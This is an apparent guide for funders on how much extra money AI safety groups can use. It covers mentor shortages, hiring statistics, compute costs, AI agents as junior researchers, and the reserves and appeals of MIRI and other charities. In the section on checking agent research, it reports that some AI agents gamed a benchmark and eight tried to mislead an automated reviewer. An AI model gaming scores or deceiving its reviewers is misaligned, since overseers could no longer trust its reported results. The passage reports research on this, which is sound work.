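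In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and published the results on the EA Forum. He concluded that a major obstacle for technical organizations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even with money available, each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffered. Organizations therefore looked for people who could work almost independently from the start, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, a pattern Teichman calls hyper-selectivity.

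Some larger organizations were an exception because they could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. A donation can't lift such a limit unless the institution agrees to change it, so a grantmaker considering a team inside a university, company or government should ask who decides how many people the team may employ.

His interviewees also expected that within two to five years AI would reduce demand for junior researchers who mainly run experiments. Senior engineers were getting more from AI tools because they could spot and fix badly designed code that juniors often accepted. Lower demand for juniors would reduce the value of a grant that trains people to run experiments, perhaps before the grant ends. AI might also let a mentor produce more without taking on newcomers.

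Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, and it doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view. MATS chose the organizations, and fewer of the interviews were about governance. MATS also raises money to train researchers, so it gains if donors believe the field lacks talent. But it mainly trains people at an early stage, so finding a shortage of senior researchers would help it less than finding a shortage of early-stage ones.

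The review from April 2026 reached the same conclusion, citing research by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. This agreement is weaker evidence because the review also relied on Teichman's interviews and other material from MATS. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, warned that much of the review rested on what a few people and organizations had published. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a separate survey of 38 leaders of organizations about whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. Their answers describe what employers want, which may differ from what would raise their output most.

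MATS shows how much mentoring newcomers require. In summer 2026, it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2026). It has since moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026). At the same size and ratio, it would have to fill 300 mentor positions a year, each lasting a full cohort. Many of the researchers who could fill them are also needed to supervise new staff at their own organizations.

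### Managers and operations staff

A research manager can take over some of a mentor's work, such as noticing when a newcomer is stuck, but the mentor still has to judge whether the research is worth doing. If this halves the time the mentor spends on each newcomer, the mentor can supervise two in the time one used to take, provided the manager has time for both. Good research managers don't have to be outstanding researchers, so organizations can consider people they would not hire to lead research. Even so, the 2026 review found research managers particularly hard to recruit.

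Organizations seem to start needing managers once they reach a certain size. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which MATS published in 2024, drew on 31 interviews with people in the field. Technical organizations with fewer than ten staff mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 also prioritized managers and people who communicated well. A group of eight that plans to grow to 20 may therefore soon face a shortage of managers that its current staff have never experienced.

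Operations staff look after hiring, finance, contracts and everything else that lets researchers work. One senior hire can open several research posts. Suppose a group has four mentors who each spend a fifth of their time on this work, and suppose, as in the earlier example, that supervising a newcomer also takes a fifth of a mentor's time. A head of operations who takes over all of it frees enough time to supervise four newcomers. If the head of operations costs $200,000 and each newcomer $250,000, the group can now put another $1.2 million a year to use. Before the appointment, it could have taken on the same newcomers only by cutting into its mentors' research. (These figures are again invented, and founders do not always hand over as much as they intend to.)

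People who can do the job are hard to find. According to the 2026 review, which drew on unpublished data and its author's five interviews with senior operations professionals, organizations tend to find candidates who have either little experience or little commitment to the mission. They can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but for programme management or recruitment they usually want someone who already understands AI safety, because that person will make decisions that depend on that knowledge. Experienced managers have few ways to gain it, since most fellowships select for research skills.

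But some organizations may be overlooking people they could use. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven leaders and recruiters already in it. Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning how to assess candidates for operations, communications or programme management. Some advertisements combined several jobs in one post. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that tested whether candidates had attended the right events or knew the community's vocabulary.

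The career-changers in this study mostly came forward after reading an earlier article by the same authors about problems in hiring, so they may be more frustrated than most. Employers also have some reason for caution. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This is evidence against hiring on experience alone, but it also suggests that employers can reject the right person because of their CV.

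Policy groups may be short of people who know how government works. Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates lack this knowledge, and that much of it comes only from working in government. A policy group may also need staff who live in a particular capital or hold a particular citizenship. These requirements can leave very few candidates even for a well-paid post.

### When candidates take other offers

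AI companies compete with independent groups for many of the same people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes accounts from Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, of how university groups and nonprofit programmes helped them enter the field. A donor may be content with this outcome if Nanda and Wu do safety research at the companies, but the independent groups have still lost people who could have become mentors.

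Higher pay may keep or attract such people, but it can be an expensive way to grow. Suppose a group employs ten researchers at $200,000 each and wants to hire an eleventh, who has a $400,000 offer from a company. Matching the offer adds $400,000 a year to the group's costs if nobody else's pay changes, and $2.4 million if the group raises everyone else to $400,000 too. Some of that may be well spent if the raises stop existing mentors from leaving, but a grantmaker should take into account that the $2.4 million adds only one researcher.

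Pay does not always determine where people work. At least three career-changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs to look for work in the field. Companies also compete less directly for some people than it might seem. Teichman found that they rely heavily on existing engineers to build safety measures into their products, while their safety research teams are more open to candidates from fellowships.

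A group's own hiring record is a better guide than a general comparison of salaries. The grantmaker can ask for every offer the group made in the past year, the salary, whether the candidate accepted, and where those who declined went. If nearly everyone accepted, raising salaries will not help recruitment much, though the group may still be losing existing staff. If the group's preferred mentors repeatedly chose companies, the grantmaker can estimate what it would have cost to hire them.

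Spending more on existing staff can also raise output without hiring. In the Long-Term Future Fund's question session, one manager guessed that organizations not usually considered short of money could achieve 10–20% more if they spent twice as much on their staff, for example by paying for assistants or housing near the office. If staff costs make up nearly the whole budget, the extra money would do a tenth to a fifth as much good per dollar as the existing budget does on average. That could still meet a funder's bar if the organization is exceptionally good.

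### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organization that received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Many AI safety fellowships admit fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the 2026 review, yet some don't fill all their places. How can organizations be short of people when they reject so many applicants?

Rejection rates are high partly because many applicants are unsuitable and the same people apply to many places. One recruiter met candidates who could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, and hiring managers complained of AI-written applications. A grantmaker can therefore infer almost nothing from a 97% rejection rate about how many good researchers the field is turning away.

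The number of applicants whom mentors would accept is more informative. MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026, and mentors assessed the 804 people who reached the final stage. They ranked 189 as people they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With enough extra mentors like the existing ones, it could have made offers to all 189, or 50% more people. The number of acceptable applicants may be higher, since a mentor with one or two places has little reason to rank a tenth candidate. Even so, these figures are not evidence that most of the 2,000 rejected applicants lacked only a supervisor.

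Other programmes have grown without an obvious fall in standards. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3–5% acceptance rate fellowship?* noted that the Pivotal fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and guessed that the weakest person admitted to such programmes was about as good as before. If so, there had been more good applicants than places. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an earlier account that draws on hiring at Apollo Research, also reports far more good applicants than positions. However, the 2026 review found several policy fellowships that had admitted fewer people than they could take, possibly because too few applicants met basic requirements.

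Selection is also unreliable, so some rejected applicants would probably have done better than some of those accepted. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compared information from fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them, in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings.

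A coding test was especially poor at predicting how mentors would rate the people admitted. In the wider analysis by MATS (2026), a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one on this test 70–78% of the time, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

These results probably understate how well applications predict performance in the whole pool. MATS could compare only people it had admitted, and a test that rules out the weakest applicants may be useless for ranking the rest. But some of the apparent fit is likely to be luck, because there were so few fellows and several pieces of information about each. The ratings are also flawed, because mentors who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. MATS concluded that selection could identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants precisely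 was largely guesswork. It did not expect dramatic gains from a better process, because the quality of the applicants limited the cohort more than the scoring did.

An employer with few supervisors may be right to wait for a better candidate, depending on how long the person is likely to stay. Suppose a good hire produces one unit of value a year, and a bad hire takes up colleagues' time worth half a unit before leaving. The best current candidate has a 60% chance of being good, while waiting six months would turn up one with an 80% chance. Over the first year, hiring now is worth 0.4 units and waiting is worth 0.3. Over two years, the values are 1.0 and 1.1. An organization that thinks its most important work must happen within a year should accept more risk in hiring than one that expects to need the same person for a decade. One candidate in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through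 eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team, which is hard to justify if the most important work must happen within a year.

The grantmaker can ask how many people reached the final stage of the last hiring round and how many of them the group would have hired with one more supervisor. If it would have hired several, funding a mentor or manager before any junior posts makes sense. If it would have hired none, extra money for salaries will probably go unspent until the group finds better applicants or changes its hiring bar. If the group can't tell, it could use a smaller grant to try people out. Some of Teichman's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a longer fellowship but would produce less research per candidate.

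## Checking what money for compute can add

A group that can't find anyone suitable to hire may still have a use for compute, the computing power researchers need to train AI models and run experiments on them. It can rent chips from a cloud provider or pay an AI company for access to its models, and neither requires a mentor. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for results, the benefit of each extra dollar may fall only slightly over the next few hundred thousand dollars. If the group spent the same money on newcomers, the shortage of mentors would soon limit what it could achieve.

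A grantmaker can test whether a group is short of compute by asking which experiments it put off or shrank in the past six months, what each would have cost in full, and what the group would have done with the results. A group that is short of compute should be able to name several such experiments, while a group that gives only a round sum may not know what it would run.

### What safety researchers have now

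Published figures on compute spending are scarce and vary widely. Anthropic's four-month fellowship for safety researchers pays $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month in compute credits, according to *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, an article on the grants website Granted AI. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000 in pay and $180,000 in compute. AI companies can spend more on compute relative to pay. OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 and $700 million on salaries.

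At least one independent group has received much less money specifically for compute than for general support. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists its larger donations in *Funders*. Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for compute in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October. The compute grant is less than 3% of the general one, but Epoch may also spend some of its general support on compute.

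In March 2026, OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding agent Codex, which MATS's *Financial Transparency* page values at $120,000. Like a restricted donation, this in-kind gift frees money only to the extent that MATS would have bought the same access anyway, and MATS can't use the rest of the gift to rent chips.

*Just Compute* proposed a charity that would buy advanced chips and share them among academic and nonprofit researchers. A reader raised a similar objection, asking why researchers should prefer credits on the charity's machines to dollars they could spend with any provider or on something else. One reply was that chip time might become much more valuable, so buying it early could be a good investment. The proposer thought a specialized charity would be easier to run and to explain to donors, but conceded that operating a data centre was probably too much work. Credits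 make the most sense when the provider would not have given cash instead.

### A million dollars of compute or of staff

The rental price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour in April 2026, according to Tunguz (2026), a technology investor. The table uses that price, the Anthropic fellowship's compute allowance, and the earlier examples' invented cost of $250,000 a year for a newcomer.

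| Use of an extra $1 million | What it buys for one year |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | 28 chips running day and night |
| Compute at $180,000 per researcher | Enough for five or six researchers |
| Newcomers with no large compute bill | Four people |
| Newcomers with $180,000 of compute each | Two people, with $140,000 left over |

Whether hiring or compute adds more depends on how short of compute the existing researchers are. In the earlier example, a newcomer added a net 0.4 of a mentor's yearly output over two years. Two newcomers would add 0.8 and cost $1 million. If ten experienced researchers shared $1 million of compute over the same period, a 4% rise in their output would match that. Each would get $50,000 of compute a year, which could easily have that effect if they often wait for experiments but would add nothing if they already have all the compute they can use. The newcomers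 look better over a longer period because they keep producing after the second year, when the compute is gone.

Even a small improvement in a good researcher's output may justify spending a lot on compute. Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies how philanthropists concerned with the long-term future should set priorities, guessed that a safety researcher's work might be worth $10 million a year in marginal donations, depending on the person. On that estimate, $180,000 of compute is worth its cost if it raises the researcher's output by 1.8%.

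### When more compute stops helping

According to *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, researchers outside AI companies mostly don't feel short of compute, though those inside report getting a lot of value from having plenty of it. The post attributes this to outsiders not having imagined what they could do with more, and offers a guess that safety research could absorb roughly $100 million of compute a year. Another explanation is that researchers choose questions that suit the equipment they have. If so, a group needs time to design larger experiments before it can use a larger budget.

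Larger experiments also need more engineering. A group has to arrange access with providers, build the software to run jobs on many chips, and deal with failures. If $1 million of compute needs a full-time engineer at $250,000, the total cost is $1.25 million, and the group may not be able to find an engineer.

In the discussion under *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut*, one participant would give experiments very little extra money, because AI companies already run many of them and they don't address what the participant sees as the fundamental barriers to aligning AI. Another doubted that a $10,000 compute bill would ever be a reason to drop a worthwhile safety project. Both can be right, since a bill that small matters little next to a researcher's salary, but a large bill has to be justified separately.

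A group also cannot buy access to every model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as researchers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A grantmaker should ask whether a planned experiment needs unreleased models or special permissions, and whether the group already has them.

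Changes in chip supply can affect how much compute a grant buys after the funder has approved it. The rental price that Tunguz reported had risen 48% in 60 days. At the earlier price, $1 million would have rented about 41 chips for a year instead of 28. A group with a fixed grant can protect itself by reserving chips in advance, but it then has to pay for them even if its experiments are late.

### AI agents as junior researchers

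If AI agents can do some of a junior researcher's work, a group can turn compute into research without hiring. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), using ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). For each fault, four agents reviewed the literature. Then five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model to show the fault less. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results.

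The score came from three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. If the fractions on two benchmarks are 0.5 and 0.08, the geometric mean is 0.2, while the ordinary average is 0.29. If the model doesn't improve on one of the benchmarks, its score is zero, regardless of the others. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

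On all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

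Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours to beat the human ideas.

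Still, each agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid people. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs at the Blackwell price would add about $300. The total of about $1,260 is roughly what one person would earn for spending eight hours on a single idea. This estimate leaves out the literature review and the scoring, and the experiment used an older chip than the Blackwell.

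Agents did much worse when there was no benchmark to improve on. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a separate budget for chips. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with almost no human help on the engineering. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

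The agents gave up on promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped them.

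These are only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core team had also said publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Chen and colleagues may be biased in the other direction, since Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was a fellow, sells the model they tested. Both studies used the same model, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks and setup than from the model's general ability. A second run of one question with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in many of the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with stronger models.

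### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

People had already chosen the faults and tested the benchmarks before Chen and colleagues' agents began. A grantmaker considering funding agents should therefore ask how the group will know whether the agents have succeeded. A group can use existing benchmarks to check whether a model has become less sycophantic, but it may have no reliable benchmark for whether a model has hidden goals, in which case an experienced researcher has to judge each result.

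That judgement can cost more than the research. If someone spent 15 minutes on each of the 150 methods for one fault, the checking would take 37.5 hours and cost about $5,600 at $150 an hour, more than four times the cost of the search. Benchmarks avoid most of this cost by picking out the few methods worth reading, but they need protection against cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans, and a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

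Suppose a mentor has one day a week for supervision and needs two days to check one agent project like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The mentor can then check 26 projects a year. At $3,000 each, the projects would cost $78,000, plus the cost of chips. A newcomer costs $250,000 and, in the earlier examples, takes the same share of the mentor's time. Agents may therefore help a group achieve more while reducing how much money it can absorb. A group with good benchmarks can spend far more, because each hour of a mentor's time can direct many more experiments.

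A newcomer can also become a mentor, but agents with the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found cannot. If AI leads groups to take on fewer newcomers, as Teichman's interviewees expected, those groups will spend less time on supervision now but have fewer people able to judge the agents' work in a few years. That shortage will matter less if agents acquire this judgement themselves.

### Saving money to buy compute later

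In mid-2026 Stein-Perlman argued on LessWrong that donors might eventually spend tens of billions of dollars well on compute. He was thinking of an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do much of AI research and progress becomes very fast. Donors could then pay for AI labour on safety research and for experiments far larger than today's.

He estimated how much each use of money would reduce the chance of an AI takeover. An extra $1 billion for safety nonprofits might reduce it by 0.15 percentage points. The same money invested and later spent on compute might reduce it by 0.04 points, or perhaps 0.1 if donors invested unusually well. If these estimates are right, nonprofits are still the better use of the next dollar, and a grant now is worth making only if it would reduce the risk more than saving the money for compute would.

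He called the estimates for compute very unstable. Few people have studied the idea, and he was unsure whether donors could turn money into compute at that stage or use the compute well. His case for investing first also relied partly on the recent returns of two hedge funds. One reader replied that the funds could not keep up such returns with much larger sums, and that investing with borrowed money could wipe out a donor's savings if events differed only slightly from what the donor expected. One of the two funds, SALP, later crashed. In the discussion that followed, Stein-Perlman disputed a claim that it had lost nearly everything it had not invested in Anthropic.

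*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects on more practical grounds that donors who go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones tend not to do it well. Money given earlier also has more time to produce results.

Donors would be competing with AI companies for chips just when the chips were most useful to those companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, paid for by hundreds of billions of dollars of investment a year. Tens of billions from donors would buy a noticeable share, but prices could rise steeply. A Blackwell chip at $4.08 an hour costs about $36,000 a year. If it could do work for which employers now pay $250,000 a year, they might bid its price up to seven times what it is now.

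Even at that price, $10 billion would buy the equivalent of a year's work from 40,000 people, or about 36 for every person in the 2025 count of the AI safety field. Somebody would have to decide what the AI should work on and whether to believe the results. In a forum discussion of how to spend $1 billion on AI labour at such a time, one participant suggested asking for strategic advice, which people are bad at producing, but added that it would be hard to know whether to trust it.

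Donors who find the argument plausible can pay now for better ways of checking AI research. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would take a few examples of a newly discovered fault and build a realistic test for it that the model would struggle to recognize as a test. Building such tools takes experienced researchers, so for now the shortage of people that limits other funding also limits this.

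## Asking for spending plans and reading the accounts

Most groups that apply for money have a plan for using it, and a grantmaker has to judge whether they could carry it out. The best place to start is a group's accounts, which record what it did with the money it already had. The grantmaker can then ask what the group would do with different amounts and who would do the work.

### What the accounts can show

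In its early years, GiveWell checked four things in a charity's finances: whether the charity was large enough to absorb substantial extra funds, whether its spending had been growing, whether its assets were reasonable for its size, and which programmes took most of the money and were expanding. One bad answer did not rule a charity out. The last was the hardest to check, because audits and tax returns don't usually contain the figures and some charities would not share them.

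Most American nonprofits file a public tax return, Form 990, each year, and many also publish audited accounts. The table shows MIRI's finances in millions of dollars. The figures up to 2024 come from the tax returns in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and those for 2025 from MIRI's *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
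|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 12.4 |

At the end of 2021, MIRI had enough reserves to cover more than four years of spending. GiveWell worried that charities with very large assets might be accumulating money because they couldn't spend it productively, and MIRI was indeed scaling back its technical research at the time. But over the next three years it spent $18.7 million and took in only $5.3 million. It ran no fundraisers in those years because it didn't need to, so the low income doesn't prove that donors had lost interest. Still, without the reserves it would have had to raise much more or make deep cuts. High reserves can be prudent when income may fall by 90% from one year to the next, but they also let a group continue for years without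 persuading anyone that its work is still worth funding.

A group with very low reserves may have to lay people off if a grant arrives late, and good candidates may not leave a secure job for one with three months' funding. Money can be unusually valuable to such a group, but the grantmaker should find out whether other funders have considered the group and declined to fund it.

Charities and funders use different figures for a sensible runway. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives a target of 12 months, while MIRI aims for at least two years. In 2019 GiveWell generally counted no more than three years of runway. That year Deworm the World, a programme that treats children for parasitic worms, wanted $1.7 million for its work in India. GiveWell estimated that the money would do 100 times as much good as cash transfers, but gave the request low priority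 because Deworm the World's reserves could already pay for the work and a longer runway was unlikely to change its plans in the next year.

Some reserves are not available when a group needs them. MIRI had $15 million in financial assets at the end of 2024, but only $8.7 million was available for general use within a year, according to its *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025). At MIRI's 2025 rate of spending, the full amount would last about two years and the available amount a little over one. The longer estimate proved closer because donors had restricted nearly all of the rest by date, and those restrictions ended during 2025. If donors had restricted that money to a particular project instead, the shorter estimate would have been closer.

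A surplus also needs explaining. METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. It may have raised money faster than it could hire, or a funder may have given it several years' support at once. The grantmaker can ask how much of the surplus METR has already committed to later years.

### Whether the group spent last year's budget

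A group that spent far less than it planned probably had positions it could not fill. MIRI spent more than it planned. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) projected spending of $5.6 million for that year and $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025. Its audited spending was $6.5 million in 2024 and $7.7 million in 2025. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) still expected to spend only $7.1 million that year.

MIRI's spending on salaries fell from $4.3 million to $3.9 million in 2025, while spending on contractors nearly doubled to $1.5 million and advertising rose from $250 to $350,000. That year MIRI promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Salaries for outreach rose by 31% and those for research fell by 45%, though some of this may be the same people moving from research to outreach. The accounts are therefore good evidence that MIRI can spend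 money on a campaign but weak evidence that it can hire.

One-off costs can make steady spending look like a planned cut. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, used $3.1 million of donations in 2025 and said it needed about $2 million to maintain the same operations in 2026. The difference was mostly a $1 million mortgage payment postponed from 2024. A grantmaker who saw only the totals might have thought Lightcone was planning to cut its work by a third.

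Accounts are also old by the time they are published. MIRI's auditors signed the 2025 report in July 2026, and on its *Transparency and Financials* page MIRI promises the next one in late 2027. To decide this year, the grantmaker needs the group's own monthly or quarterly figures.

### What VillageReach would do with each amount

When GiveWell first asked charities how they would use extra funding, it got poor answers, partly because charities said what they thought it wanted to hear and often guessed wrong. It got a much better answer in late 2009 from VillageReach, which supplied vaccines and other medical goods to rural health centres in Mozambique. VillageReach first stated the minimum it needed to keep going, but GiveWell wanted to know the maximum it could use productively. After further discussion, VillageReach described what it would do at several levels of funding, which GiveWell's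 *VillageReach's answer to the "room for more funding" question* calls scenario analysis.

| Extra unrestricted money | What would follow |
|---|---|
| None | VillageReach restarts its programme in the province of Cabo Delgado or in part of Niassa, but not both |
| $400,000 | It works in both for the next year |
| More than $1.5 million | It also plans to enter further provinces, at about $1 million a year |
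| More than $2.5 million within a year | GiveWell probably stops recommending it |

GiveWell could check VillageReach's progress against the plan. In 2010 VillageReach received about $2 million in unrestricted money, just over half of it because of GiveWell's recommendation. GiveWell's *Your dollars at work* (2011) reported that by early 2011 the expansion was on time in Cabo Delgado but 6 to 12 months late elsewhere. Most of the 2010 money had arrived, or become predictable, only in December.

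VillageReach had relied on other sources to pay the health workers who carried the vaccines. When that money did not come through, the workers stopped making deliveries in the first two provinces for several months in 2011. VillageReach then decided to pay them itself when necessary. GiveWell reported that by March 2012, expected costs had roughly doubled and VillageReach had cut its plan from eight provinces to four.

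GiveWell's estimates of room for more funding also changed. In October 2011 it thought VillageReach had no short-term room, and the next month it withdrew VillageReach's top ranking. In March 2012 it estimated the room for that year at about $1.5 million. The project's total projected cost had not changed much, but the estimate changed because time had passed and some of the spending had been rescheduled. By late 2012, GiveWell could not give a specific figure. Its best guess was that VillageReach had decided to put some unrestricted money into other projects because foundations were less interested in the Mozambique programme than it had hoped.

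VillageReach also faced diminishing returns. In the province of Gaza, it expected that reaching the last 27% of health centres, in the thinly populated north, would cost as much as reaching the 73% in the south. A dollar spent in the south would reach about 2.7 times as many centres as a dollar spent in the north. VillageReach had no funds for the north.

The scenarios were too optimistic because they depended on somebody else paying the health workers, but they were specific enough for GiveWell to see this. A plan from an AI safety group may depend on an AI company giving it access to a model, or on a government agency using its results, and a grantmaker should ask about this before making a grant. Scenarios also can't show whether the work is effective. GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012) reopened that question after donors had given VillageReach more than $2 million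 on GiveWell's advice.

Some AI safety appeals come close to scenario analysis. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, set out a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026 and an expanded one of $5.1 million. The larger budget would raise its staff from about 13 full-time equivalents to 16, at roughly $320,000 for each additional person. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to shut down if it could not secure $1.4 million, needed $2 million to carry on as before, and hoped for $3 million. The first $500,000 given to Lightcone would therefore achieve very little unless other donors brought the total to at least $1.4 million.

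### Good proposals without money

A charity that makes grants can give more direct evidence. GiveWell asked such charities for examples of strong proposals that they had rejected or underfunded because they lacked money. A high rejection rate alone would not have shown a lack of money, since a charity may reject most applicants and still fund every reasonable one. In GiveWell's *Going deeper on "room for more funding"*, the best answer came from the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. It shared approved and rejected proposals, and GiveWell found it fairly clear that money limited the number of nets it could distribute.

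The question suits AI safety funders that pass money on to smaller projects. The grantmaker should read a few of the proposals the funder turned down, because the funder has an incentive to call them strong.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Because forecasts are so uncertain, Animal Charity Evaluators (2018) gave its estimates as ranges. It thought each range had a 90% chance of containing the true amount, with the remaining 10% split equally between higher and lower amounts. For The Humane League, which had a budget of $4.5 million, the range for additional funding was $600,000 to $4 million. On that estimate, the charity had a 95% chance of being able to use at least $600,000 effectively, but only a 5% chance of being able to use more than $4 million. Between those amounts, a larger gift carries a greater risk that the last part of it will do little good.

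Six months later, the evaluators checked how much the charities had raised. The Humane League had received or been promised about $4 million, and the evaluators concluded that it still had room for $1 million to $4.5 million before their next recommendations. Because they subtracted the new money from an estimate that was largely six months old, they could find out that a charity had already raised enough, but not that its plans had failed.

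By 2022 Animal Charity Evaluators was asking charities how they would spend a specific amount of unexpected money, then rating its confidence in each answer. It was more confident when money was the main obstacle and the proposed growth was in line with the charity's past, and less confident when the charity would have to recruit people who were hard to find or work somewhere unfamiliar. In one example, the evaluators have high confidence that a charity could absorb $200,000 and medium confidence in $1 million, and the charity's reserves are $100,000 below target. They might estimate its room for more funding at $700,000 for the first year. They give no formula, but adding the $200,000, half of the less certain $800,000, and the $100,000 shortfall in reserves produces the same figure.

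### Questions for an AI safety group

A grantmaker should ask who will supervise each new hire and how many hours a week that person has free. If one person would supervise five hires, the group may be short of mentors, whatever its budget. The grantmaker can also ask when the group first advertised each open post. Another grant will not make it easier to fill a post that has been open for nine months with its salary already in the budget.

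A funder can also usefully ask what the group would cut first if it lost a tenth of its income. The answer gives some idea of the value of the last dollars in its present budget, which should be close to the value of the next dollar. Suppose a group says it would first cut a newsletter few people read, but would use more money to hire an outstanding researcher. It could stop the newsletter now and put the savings towards the researcher. Unless a donor's restriction or a contract prevents this, the group is either understating the newsletter's value or overstating the researcher's.

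Finally, the grantmaker can ask what the last large grant changed. Ideally, the group would name the jobs the grant created, say whether the same people still hold them, and compare what those people have done with the plan in the original application. A group that cannot tell what it would have done without the grant may still be excellent, but its forecast for the next grant deserves less trust.

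### Reading MIRI's appeal

MIRI's December 2025 appeal shows how donors can compare an organization's reserves with its spending plans. MIRI now has communications and governance teams, which try to persuade the public and governments to halt the race to build superintelligence. It asked for $6 million, with a stretch target of $10 million. Without any donations, it expected to finish the year with $10 million in reserves. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million, and its upper projection was above $10 million.

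The $6 million target follows from MIRI's aim of holding two years' reserves:

target = 2 × yearly budget − reserves

The same formula gives the stretch target if the yearly budget is $10 million. MIRI could have paid for its median 2026 plan without any donations, but it would have started 2027 with only $2 million. So the appeal was largely for money to spend in 2027. It could still affect 2026, because MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two people for communications or many more, and said this depended partly on funding.

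The target depends heavily on the choice of runway. MIRI (2017) set its targets to keep a year and a half of expenses in reserve. By that standard, MIRI would have needed another $2 million in 2025, while by the Center on Long-Term Risk's 12-month standard it already had $2 million too much. A 10% error in the yearly budget would change the target by $1.6 million.

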